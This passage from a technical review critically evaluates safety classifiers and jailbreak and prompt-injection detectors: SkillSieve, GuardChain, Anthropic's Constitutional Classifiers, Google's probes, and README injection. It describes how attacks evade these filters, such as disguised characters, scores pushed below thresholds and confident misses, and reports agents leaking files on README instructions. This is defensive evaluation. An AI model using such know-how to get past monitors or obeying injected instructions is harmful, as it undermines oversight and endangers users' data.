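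A more sensitive gate would recover only some of these losses. Yang, Ying and colleagues traced 1,935 misses by four scanners running on rules alone. In 83% of cases, the rules did not cover the attack or the attack was in plain language. In another 16%, the scanner found something suspicious but rated it too low to block the skill. A lower threshold can help with this 16%, but not with attacks that no rule matches.

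### One hundred disguised samples

Hou and Yang also tested SkillSieve against evasion. They inserted an attack that steals passwords or keys into harmless templates and disguised it in five ways, with 20 variants of each. SkillSieve caught all 100. For each disguise, they report the first-stage score and the rule that matched:

| Disguise | First-stage score | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded commands | 0.35 | Obfuscation |
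| Attack split between files | 0.40 | Credential theft |
| Attack that waits for a condition | 0.70 | Conditional trigger |
| Attack that starts after a delay | 0.70 | Time delay |
| Lookalike characters in the name | 0.80 | Prompt injection |

SkillSieve sends a skill to the language models only if it scores at least 0.3 in the first stage, so every sample it caught must have reached that score. The test therefore contained no attack that the rules missed, and it doesn't test whether the language models would catch one. Three of the five rules were for the disguise itself. In the other two cases, the disguise left other suspicious content visible. For example, the skill with lookalike characters also contained an instruction to keep something from the user.

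The first stage's perfect recall on the main benchmark is also weak evidence, because Hou and Yang chose the threshold using the same skills. The lowest-scoring malicious skill scored 0.35, and they set the threshold at 0.3, the highest round number that missed none. Even if they had set the threshold beforehand, catching all 55 malicious skills would be compatible with a true recall as low as 93.5%.

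The 55 skills are also less varied than their number suggests, since most come from authors who also appear in the separate set that Hou and Yang used to train another detector. Zhao and colleagues traced 88% of the malicious skills they confirmed on ClawHub to two publishers. ClawHub had removed all of those skills by July 2026, so a first stage that recognises these publishers' habits may do little against new attackers.

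A proper test would start with a skill author who has the 60 rules. SkillSieve's code is public, so the author could privately run its first stage on a draft in about 38 milliseconds. In the firewall tests by Floris and colleagues, an attacker who could see exact scores cut recall by a third or more.

The testers would need to fix the threshold in advance, using skills from other authors, and allow a set number of drafts. They would also have to run each rewritten skill in a sandbox, as Guo and colleagues did, because a draft that passes the rules but no longer works is not a successful evasion. They should then send the working drafts that pass the rules to the language models anyway. If the models detected most of them, the weakness would be in the gate, and an operator could fix it by sending more skills to the models. Otherwise, sending more skills would help little.

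Hou and Yang trained a conventional classifier on the first stage's features. Its F1 fell from 0.92 on the benchmark to 0.67 on skills by authors absent from its training data. It also rated at least one malicious skill as almost certainly harmless. They therefore use the classifier to label skills malicious without further review, which avoids 32% of the later reviews, but never to label them safe. The rules clear 86% of the registry, and Hou and Yang do not report testing them on unfamiliar authors in the same way.

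## GuardChain: when the cheap first stage is confidently wrong

GuardChain, which Majhi and colleagues built to screen prompts for a language model, takes the risk that Hou and Yang avoided: it lets a cheap trained classifier clear prompts without further review. It looks for jailbreaks, prompts meant to make the model break its rules, in up to three stages:

1. Regular expressions search the prompt for typical signs of prompt injection and for fragments of system commands.
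2. A word-frequency classifier scores the remaining prompts from 0 to 1. GuardChain blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65 and passes one that scores below 0.35.
3. Mamba-130M, a small neural model that processes the words in order, decides the doubtful cases in between.

The design looks promising because the last two stages make different mistakes. In one test, only 23% of the errors were prompts that both a word-frequency classifier and Mamba got wrong. But Mamba can correct a mistake only if the second stage gives that prompt a doubtful score.

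### What a low score means

The second stage uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts words but gives rare ones more weight. A common version of the formula is

count in this text × log(number of training texts / number of training texts that contain the word).

Suppose an office trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails. "The" occurs in all of them, so it gets a weight of log 1 = 0. "Prize" occurs in 10 of them, so each mention gets a weight of log 100, or about 4.6. The filter then learns how strongly each word points to spam. "Television" occurs in none of them, so the filter ignores it. The earlier message that offered a television at no charge would probably get a low score, because it contains almost nothing the filter has learned to associate with spam. A low score can mean either that a message resembles harmless mail or that the words indicating spam were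 missing from the training emails.

The doubtful band works only if the scores are calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls a model perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a perfectly calibrated filter gives emails a spam score of 0.1, it is 90% confident that each one is harmless, and 90% of them are.

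Suppose spammers switch to televisions, and 700 of the next 1,000 emails that score 0.1 are spam. The filter's confidence is still 90%, but it is right only 30% of the time. With GuardChain's band, all 1,000 would pass without a further check.

The usual measure of this problem, expected calibration error, sorts N items into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

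where group m contains nₘ items. The gap in the television example is 60 percentage points. An operator can calibrate a classifier by adjusting its scores to fit labeled examples, as Majhi and colleagues did with one of theirs, but the adjustment is reliable only for prompts that resemble those examples.

### Familiar sources

Majhi and colleagues combined nine public collections and removed duplicates, which left 43,523 prompts, 55% of them attacks. For the first test they split the prompts at random, so the training and test prompts came from the same sources. The next table also gives results for the two harder tests.

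| Classifier | Familiar sources (F1) | Unseen sources (recall) | Disguised characters (F1) | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word frequencies) | 0.964 | 27.0% | 0.910 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM (word frequencies) | 0.968 | 26.0% | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 97.5% | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 47.9% | 0.684 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 | $13.54 |

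The SVM (support vector machine) adds up weights, and LightGBM combines many small decision trees. DeBERTa and Gemma are transformers, the usual design for language models, and Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned both for this task.

On prompts from familiar sources, the choice of classifier hardly matters, and the one that uses the least compute is good enough. Even so, LightGBM flagged 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 27 of its alarms would be correct.

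The full pipeline had an F1 of 0.911, worse than LightGBM alone, and made roughly 340 to 410 more errors on 5,924 prompts. The regular expressions are the likely cause, because they classified 18% of the prompts before any trained model could score them. An appendix reports an F1 of 0.971 for LightGBM and Mamba with a doubtful band and apparently no regular expressions. Only 1.9% of the prompts reached Mamba, so it could not have corrected many errors.

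### Unseen sources

For the second test, Majhi and colleagues trained the word-frequency classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five. The two groups differ in content as well as authorship. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that AdvBench, one of the five, contains direct harmful requests. A classifier that has learned the typical wording of jailbreak tricks will find little of it in these requests, because they don't use tricks.

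GuardChain used LightGBM as its second stage here.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught (of 3,196) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 1 | 0 |
| Regular expressions and LightGBM | 889 | 3 |
| Full pipeline, with Mamba on doubtful cases | 1,286 | 7 |
| Mamba on every prompt | about 3,116 | 42 |

The pipeline sent 20% of the prompts to Mamba, which raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. Majhi and colleagues attribute this small gain to 2,307 attacks, or 72%, that the first stage scored as benign so confidently that they never reached Mamba. Their own counts show that this figure is too high, because Mamba caught 397 of those attacks and so must have received at least that many. At most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, were confident misses.

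The test set makes Mamba look better than it is because, as mentioned earlier, 97% of the prompts are attacks. Mamba's F1 of 0.981 is slightly below what a detector would get by flagging everything. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, which barely affects F1 but would make it unusable on ordinary traffic if the rate held there. Balanced accuracy, which the skew does not distort, is about 78% for Mamba and 67% for the pipeline, a lead of 11 points compared with 41 points on F1. All 100 harmless prompts came from one collection, so the 42% rate is only a rough guide.

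Mamba may also have had an unfair advantage. Majhi and colleagues used the same trained copy for all three tests, and its training included disguised prompts. They made those prompts from all nine collections, so the training may have included material from the five "unseen" ones. That could have raised Mamba's score considerably. When they trained Gemma on the shuffled mix of all nine, its F1 on this test rose from 0.795 to 0.997, though the mix must have contained many of the test prompts themselves.

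The versions of Gemma and DeBERTa in the table are therefore better evidence for semantic classification. Gemma caught 66.5% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 47.9%, compared with about 26% for the word-frequency classifiers. This is a large gain, but even Gemma missed about a third of the attacks.

Llama-Guard-3-1B, a ready-made guard tested in the same paper, caught none of the 3,196 attacks. A fault in the test setup seems more likely than the explanation Majhi and colleagues give, which is that the guard's categories do not cover prompt injection. The test sets include many direct requests for harm, and Fomin found that a Llama Guard model caught 97.4% of harmful requests.

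Other detectors also lose accuracy on new sources. Fomin trained activation probes on 16 of 17 prompt collections and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, fell from above 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.92 across four language models. A separate classifier using the same kind of data could tell which collection a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. The probes may therefore have relied partly on recognising the source, though Fomin does not claim that this caused the drop.

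Word-frequency models are especially prone to relying on style. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined one that classified chatbots' answers and found that it associated "start by" and "here are" with successful jailbreaks. These phrases also appear in harmless answers, such as recipes.

### Disguised characters

The third test used the familiar prompts with altered spelling. A program replaced some letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, introduced typing errors and inserted invisible characters. It changed both attacks and harmless prompts, so the changes did not indicate which prompts were attacks.

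LightGBM, a lightweight classifier working from text counts, had an F1 of 0.948, more than 26 points above the fine-tuned language model Gemma, at 0.687. Counting short runs of characters helps against misspelling, since "w1nner" still contains "nner", but it cannot be the main reason for the gap, because an SVM that counted only whole words and word pairs scored 0.910.

The difference probably comes from the training data. Majhi and colleagues state that every model in this test trained on undisguised text, but other parts of the paper contradict this. They say Mamba's training included disguised prompts. For the word-frequency classifiers, they list a separate disguised training set of 27,641 prompts and a separate decision threshold. They mention no such training for Gemma or DeBERTa.

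An appendix also reports that LightGBM has an F1 of only about 0.35 on the disguised prompts, compared with 0.97 on the familiar ones and 0.99 on the supposedly unseen ones. A classifier trained on undisguised prompts from all nine collections would produce this pattern, so the 0.948 almost certainly comes from a version trained on disguised text.

If so, the 26-point gap mostly reflects LightGBM's training on disguised prompts. Without that training, LightGBM scores about 0.35, well below Gemma's 0.69. Nobody has reported Gemma's score after the same kind of training, which would be the fair comparison with LightGBM's 0.948. Normalising the text first would also reverse many of the digit and invisible-character changes, and might help every classifier.

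This also resolves a contradiction about the doubtful band. In the main results, widening the band on disguised text changes F1 by only 0.002, because a second stage that has practised with the disguise makes few mistakes for Mamba to correct. In the appendix, the second stage lacks that practice and the band matters enormously:

| Second stage | Doubtful band | Sent to Mamba | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
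| LightGBM | 0.45 to 0.55 | 3.6% | 0.35 |
| LightGBM | 0.15 to 0.85 | 34.4% | 0.65 |
| SVM | 0.45 to 0.55 | 6.1% | 0.49 |
| SVM | 0.15 to 0.85 | 54.6% | 0.82 |

With the SVM as the first stage, sending 55% of the prompts to the second stage instead of 6% raised F1 by 33 points. F1 was still about 10 points lower than when Mamba checked every prompt, because the SVM scored many attacks below 0.15, too low to be sent on. An operator who tuned the band of scores to send on using familiar prompts would have had no reason to make it this wide.

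### What the pipeline saves

DeBERTa costs 45 times as much per prompt as the SVM, and Gemma 80 times as much. These ratios are slightly too high because they use an SVM cost of $0.17 per million prompts, while its measured speed and the quoted hourly price give $0.19. All the prices are estimates, because Majhi and colleagues timed the models on their own machines but applied the rental prices of other, generally smaller machines.

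GuardChain also reports that its pipeline costs up to five times less than running the neural stage on every prompt, but that holds only when the neural stage is Gemma. With Mamba, I calculate from the published prices that the saving on familiar prompts is a little under threefold. For prompts from unseen sources, the reported cost is $3.58 per million, against $6.80 for running Mamba on every prompt. The $3.58 leaves out the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts that went on to Mamba. Including it brings the pipeline to about $4.15, a saving of less than $3 per million prompts.

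The pipeline is also slower than Mamba alone, because LightGBM needs 49 milliseconds for each prompt it scores. The pipeline averaged 33 milliseconds on familiar prompts and 43 on unseen sources, while Mamba took 24. The SVM needs only about 3 milliseconds per prompt, so it would be a much cheaper and faster first filter. With the wide band on disguised text, an SVM followed by Mamba would cost about $3.90 per million.

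Saving money, then, is a weak reason to let LightGBM clear prompts when the neural model is as small as Mamba. A better reason is to reduce Mamba's false alarms, which the pipeline cut from 42 to 7 in the unseen-source test by keeping most of the harmless prompts away from it. Saving money is a stronger reason when the second model is much larger. *CT0* (2026) reports a cascade that sends requests scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower judge. The cascade caught 94.4% of harmful requests while using the judge on a third of the traffic. The judge alone caught more at a similar false-positive rate, so the cascade's advantage was its lower cost.

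### Better confidence, or a better router?

Replacing the word counter with a language model would not by itself make the confidence scores reliable. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine language-model guards from 2024 and earlier, and most were overconfident. The guard that classified prompts best had an average calibration error of 14.4%. On jailbreaks, its F1 was 92.8% but its calibration error was 34.9%, so a guard can classify well and still give unreliable confidence scores.

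*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out a problem that would remain even with perfect calibration. An operator can use a calibrated score to judge how likely the small model is to be wrong, but not whether the larger model would be right. Sending a prompt to the larger model is a waste if both would make the same mistake.

Lee and colleagues measured how much ideal routing between two versions of Llama Guard could improve results. The small model had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. Using the large model only where it was right and the small one was wrong would raise F1 to 0.81 while sending on just 5% of cases. They then trained a real router to predict these cases from the small model's internal activations. Its average F1 at picking them was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for choosing the cases in a doubtful band, and it did better than the band on five of six test sets.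 Three methods of recalibrating the small model each lowered the band's F1, to between 0.17 and 0.29.

A trained router still depends on its examples. Majhi and colleagues trained one on undisguised prompts, and it sent only 0.4% of disguised ones to Mamba. Its F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.39 for a fixed band. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) found a similar problem with photographs in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*. As the images gradually degraded, a small classifier sent fewer of them to the larger one, even though its own accuracy was falling.

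An operator can set the first stage to flag far too much and send everything it flags to the second stage, as Anthropic does in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), so that escalation doesn't depend on the first stage being unsure. This approach also fails if the first stage gives new attacks very low scores.

### Attackers who respond

None of GuardChain's three tests included an adaptive attacker. The attacks from unseen sources got past the second stage although nobody had written them to evade it, so a deliberate attempt would probably succeed more often. The SVM adds up word weights, so it may be vulnerable to the same probing for innocent words that worked against Lowd and Meek's spam filters. An attacker would have to push the SVM's score below 0.35 rather than 0.5, but would then avoid Mamba altogether. Widening the band of scores that GuardChain passes to the second stage makes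 this harder but sends more inputs to Mamba.

Majhi and colleagues ran one test in which the attack develops over several prompts. They generated 500 conversations of five prompts each, which followed fixed templates from an academic question to a known attack. LightGBM flagged every conversation, typically by the second prompt. However, all 500 were malicious, so LightGBM may have just recognised the templates' wording, and it might also flag a student who asks similar questions. The SVM flagged only the final prompt in 71% of the conversations, so it would have missed an attacker who stopped one prompt earlier.

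## Anthropic's and Google's classifiers: the cost of judging meaning at scale

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use trained classifiers to stop people from getting dangerous help from their language models, Claude and Gemini. GuardChain ran its neural model only on doubtful prompts, but these companies use a classifier to score every message, so even a low false-positive rate leads to many mistaken refusals. A service with ten million harmless exchanges a day would refuse 38,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.38%, and 5,000 at 0.05%. Anthropic published both rates, a year apart, but they don't measure quite the same thing.

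### From a written policy to a classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should forbid and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives one for chemical weapons, which forbids, for example, help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.

A language model without the usual refusals then writes questions and answers for every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these and combine them with known jailbreaks, so the classifier is trained on many wordings of each forbidden idea. Anthropic can generate thousands of wordings in advance, whereas a spam filter learns a new one only after users report it. If the policy changes, engineers edit the list of categories and generate new examples.

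Including the allowed categories in the training data improved robustness by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms, probably because the classifier learned to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry.

One classifier reads the user's input, and another scores Claude's reply after every token, because the reply appears on the screen as Claude produces it. The output classifier tries to predict whether the complete reply will be harmful. If z₁ to zₜ are its raw scores so far, and σ converts a raw score to a probability, the score for the reply is

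max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)).

The service stops the reply when the maximum score passes a threshold. The maximum is the right choice because nobody can take back text the user has already read. In 1.17% of about 10,000 simulated attacks, the system let a harmful amount of text through before stopping the reply.

The input classifier judges form as well as meaning. It is instructed to flag any conversation that sets up a code, whatever the code conceals, and anything too garbled to understand. These rules cover cases where the classifier can't determine the meaning, but they would also flag someone who wanted help with a cipher for a treasure hunt.

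### Thousands of hours of human testing

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Everyone had the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. The testers knew the system's general design. For most of the programme, they learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what an unguarded model would provide.

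The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half of the unguarded model's detail. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail, and none contained more than five answers in full detail. One report initially seemed successful, but only because a software fault had kept sending text after the classifier flagged it.

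These testers could adapt, so this was a much harder test than the fixed samples used for most published recall figures. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with more examples of harmless content and a policy limited to chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and, according to Anthropic's later summary for general readers, 4.4% with them. The test included techniques absent from the training data, but nobody revised prompts that failed. These classifiers needed little enough compute to deploy, but the other well-known result, withstanding thousands of hours of human attack, came from a different system.

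The deployable system refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19. It also increased computation by 23.7%, nearly all of it for processing users' input. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so input made up 97% of the text the classifiers processed.

A broader policy leads to more refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's policy, which covered more than chemical weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

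### Reading the question with the answer

A classifier that reads only the model's reply can't always tell what the reply means without the question. "Yes, noon, the usual place," for example, could be about lunch or a fire drill. Reading only the prompt can also be insufficient, because what a prompt asks for is sometimes unclear until the model starts to answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up from January 2026, therefore replaces the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt, then scores the reply as it is generated, with the prompt still in context. The paper compares this classifier with a rebuilt version of the old pair and with two designs that use less compute. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives.

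| System | Added computation (old pair = 100) | Serious failures found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

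The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as the old pair, but the failure counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong, chance would produce a result this good for the exchange classifier about 1 time in 4. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 20.

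The rounds of testing also differed. In later rounds, testers could see sample questions with grading guides, which made them more efficient, and Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes may have made the newer systems look weaker than they are.

As in the 2004 spam game, disguise has a drawback for the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, one kind of disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. A jailbreak that makes the model this much worse at science is less useful to someone who needs correct instructions. But the gap between the two results suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that harms the model's performance even less.

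### A first stage that costs almost nothing

The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the pair it replaced. To save money, Anthropic's researchers first put a smaller language model in front of it. The small model cost about a third as much per exchange and passed on about 10% of the traffic. For every dollar it would have cost to run the exchange classifier on everything, the two stages together cost about 43 cents, with 33 going to the small model and 10 to the exchange classifier. The small model accounted for 77% of the total, so any further saving had to come mainly from that stage.

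They replaced it with an activation probe. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs less than 1/20,000 of the arithmetic that a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs.

A probe that scores a reply in progress is awkward to train. Two replies can begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one of them turns harmful. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. To prevent this, the researchers first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word has little effect. If z̄ₜ is this average at token t, the weight of that position in training is

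wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Positions that look harmless to the probe get almost no weight, so it isn't penalised for passing the opening paragraph. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single one would cut off the user's reply.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

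0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe's score still counts at this stage because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, their scores agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers tuned the weights for this comparison on the same attacks, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably matters little.

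In December 2025, Anthropic ran the finished system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", which normally means the system records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to the final system's 0.05%. The rebuilt old pair refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that baseline is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks the system flagged, and the paper doesn't report how many, so the precision is unknown.

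### Probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike the exchange classifier, they process only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues focused particularly on prompts that contain entire codebases and average more than 900,000 tokens. At that length, averaging the scores across the prompt hides almost any harmful request.

Taking the single highest score has the opposite problem, because any one of the hundreds of thousands of scores in a long prompt can cause a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers' preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. The next table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt along with a fixed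 instruction.

| Type of prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preferred probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Questions about security | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Very long | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Very long | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
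| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| New, machine-written jailbreaks | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The preferred probe worked well on very long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones. Training a different kind of probe directly on long prompts gave slightly better overall results but took 22 times as much compute.

The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and new jailbreaks as Flash did. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this, because the probe was trained on multi-turn attacks but not on known jailbreaks, and it did better than Flash on known jailbreaks. A low overall error can therefore hide a serious weakness against one kind of attack, and an adaptive attacker will look for such a weakness.

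One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested had an overall error of 2.50%. That was lower than the 3.71% of Flash Lite, the smallest model, but higher than the 2.04% of Flash and the 2.21% of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results contradict the paper's claim that the probe "outperforms all LLMs". Coming within half a percentage point of the larger models is still impressive for such a cheap classifier.

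The best results came from using both, with Flash checking only the prompts that the first stage could not classify confidently, about 8% at one setting. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and the fiftieth may come from different settings, since checking 8% of the prompts would normally cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse. However, most of the differences are within the margin of error. This approach also cannot catch attacks that the first stage confidently passes, as GuardChain's results showed.

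### Refusals fall on specialists

Sharma and colleagues' deployable classifiers increased refusals by an average of 0.38 percentage points on general traffic, but by more on chemistry. On harmless chemistry exam questions, their false-positive rate was 1.50% for MMLU, a general test with fairly easy questions, and 26.05% for GPQA, which has graduate-level ones. Of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

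The researchers found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these exam questions at the same level of robustness. They conclude that the classifiers make these errors mostly because they lack ability, and that better models will make fewer. That's plausible, because telling a dangerous synthesis from an ordinary one takes some knowledge of chemistry. But they fixed robustness at only 20%, so the trend may not hold at the much stricter settings a real service needs.

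Larger classifiers also cost more to run. A two-stage system reduces this cost because the second stage processes only a small part of the traffic. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. It gives no false-positive rates for specialist questions, so readers outside Anthropic can't tell from the paper whether the 26% has gone down.

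Google's results show the same pattern. Flash flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts. This is partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their probes, they counted a false alarm on unrelated traffic as 50 points, a missed attack as 5, and a false alarm on a security question as 2. By that measure, wrongly flagging one ordinary programmer is as bad as wrongly flagging 25 security engineers. The weights make sense for a company whose users include far more programmers than security engineers, but the security engineers will get most of the refusals.

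Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by blocking almost all biology questions and sending them to a less capable model instead. In a post about these safeguards that August, Anthropic said it had expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This approach is close to a topic rule, since a semantic classifier recognises the subject and a fixed policy then blocks nearly everything in it, whatever the purpose. The company also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers that limit help with developing advanced language models.

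By September 2026, Anthropic's help pages listed both of these categories among the three with the lowest false-positive rates, but gave no figures. To disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for requests in these categories even if a classifier blocks them before Claude writes anything. This makes probing more expensive for attackers, but it also means a biologist is charged when a harmless question is blocked by mistake.

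### Harder to copy than a word list

Unlike a spammer, who can read SpamAssassin's public rules, someone attacking Claude or Gemini has no access to the probe or the activations it uses. The attacker has to send each draft to the service and typically learns only whether it got through. The company can study the failed attempts and close the account. An open-weight model offers less protection, because anyone can run it and compute its activations.

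Under the principle of open design, secrecy shouldn't be the only defence. Sharma and colleagues partly tested whether their system met this standard by describing its architecture to the testers. Neither their paper nor the two later studies report a test in which human attackers had a copy of the classifier, which would be the closest equivalent to publishing a word list.

A probe also responds to context. A word rule gives "free" the same points in every message, but a language model's activations for "free" differ between "free lunch" and "free on Tuesday". Anthropic argues that these activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. Its summary cites no experiment that tests this directly, and Google's preferred probe missed 42.5% of the new jailbreaks, so probes don't reliably detect every disguised attack.

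The main disadvantage of a probe is that people cannot read and correct it the way they can a rule. If a probe blocks chemistry students, an engineer has to collect examples, retrain it and check that it still catches attacks.

Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's earlier two-stage system. Techzine (2026) reports that an alleged bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to restrict foreign access in June 2026. An outside expert who read the report on the alleged bypass denies that it was a jailbreak.

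## Harmful instructions in ordinary documentation

The classifiers at Anthropic and Google look for subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, that a trained model can usually recognise from the text. A harmful instruction in a setup guide may have no such subject. Coding agents read a project's README, the file that introduces the software and explains how to install it, and carry out the steps it lists. Most of these steps involve downloading, copying, deleting or sending something, and an attacker can request the same actions in the same words.

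### One sentence in two projects

Suppose a setup guide ends with "Send the contents of the data folder to the project archive." If the software pools readings from amateur weather stations, people install it to share that data. But if the software writes invoices, the folder holds customers' names and bank details, which nobody would want to send anywhere.

As with the invoice skill's instruction to download a converter, neither a rule nor a semantic classifier can distinguish the two guides by this sentence alone. A reviewer also has to know what the program is for, what the user asked for, what the folder contains and who controls the archive. The first two are usually clear from the guide and the user's request, but the last two are often not stated anywhere in the text.

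### Scanners and prompted models on README files

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from GitHub and inserted instructions to leak a private file. In the main experiments, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent the file to the researchers' server in up to 85% of trials.

They also tested whether six language models and 12 scanners from LLM Guard, a toolkit for screening text, could detect the instructions. Some attacks were in the README itself, and others were in a file it linked to. The table gives the share of documents flagged and omits eight scanners that detected no attacks.

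| Detector | Harmless | Attack in README | Attack in linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scanners* | | | |
| Anonymize | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| *Language models* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
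| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners' alarms barely distinguished harmful files from harmless ones, and BanCode and PromptInjection flagged both equally often. However, most of these tools are designed to detect something other than harmful instructions. Anonymize finds names and email addresses so that a program can mask them, and the default word list in BanSubstrings includes "test" and "hello", which are common in software documentation. The test is therefore weak evidence about rules written for setup guides. Kao and colleagues call all 12 scanners rule-based, but at least one, PromptInjection, uses a trained classifier.

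They conclude that the language models missed most attacks. This is true of attacks in linked files, but three of the six models caught 80% or 90% of those in the README. The description suggests that the models received only the README. If so, they could not have judged the instructions in linked files, and the remedy would be to send them those files too.

The paper gives no sample size for this comparison. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten documents of each kind. With ten, a model that raised no false alarms could have an actual false-positive rate as high as 31%, and one that caught nine of the ten attacks could have an actual recall as low as 55%.

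The models were already old in March 2026, and their prompt was minimal. It asked for a yes or no on whether the README was safe, followed by an explanation, but did not define "safe" or mention the user's task. Kao and colleagues call the result a lower bound and expect that examples or step-by-step reasoning could improve it, though perhaps with more false alarms.

People did no better. Fifteen participants reviewed three files each, and none identified the inserted instructions as suspicious. Kao and colleagues had asked them to comment on clarity, so the result applies to casual readers, and a security reviewer might do better.

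### What newer agents notice

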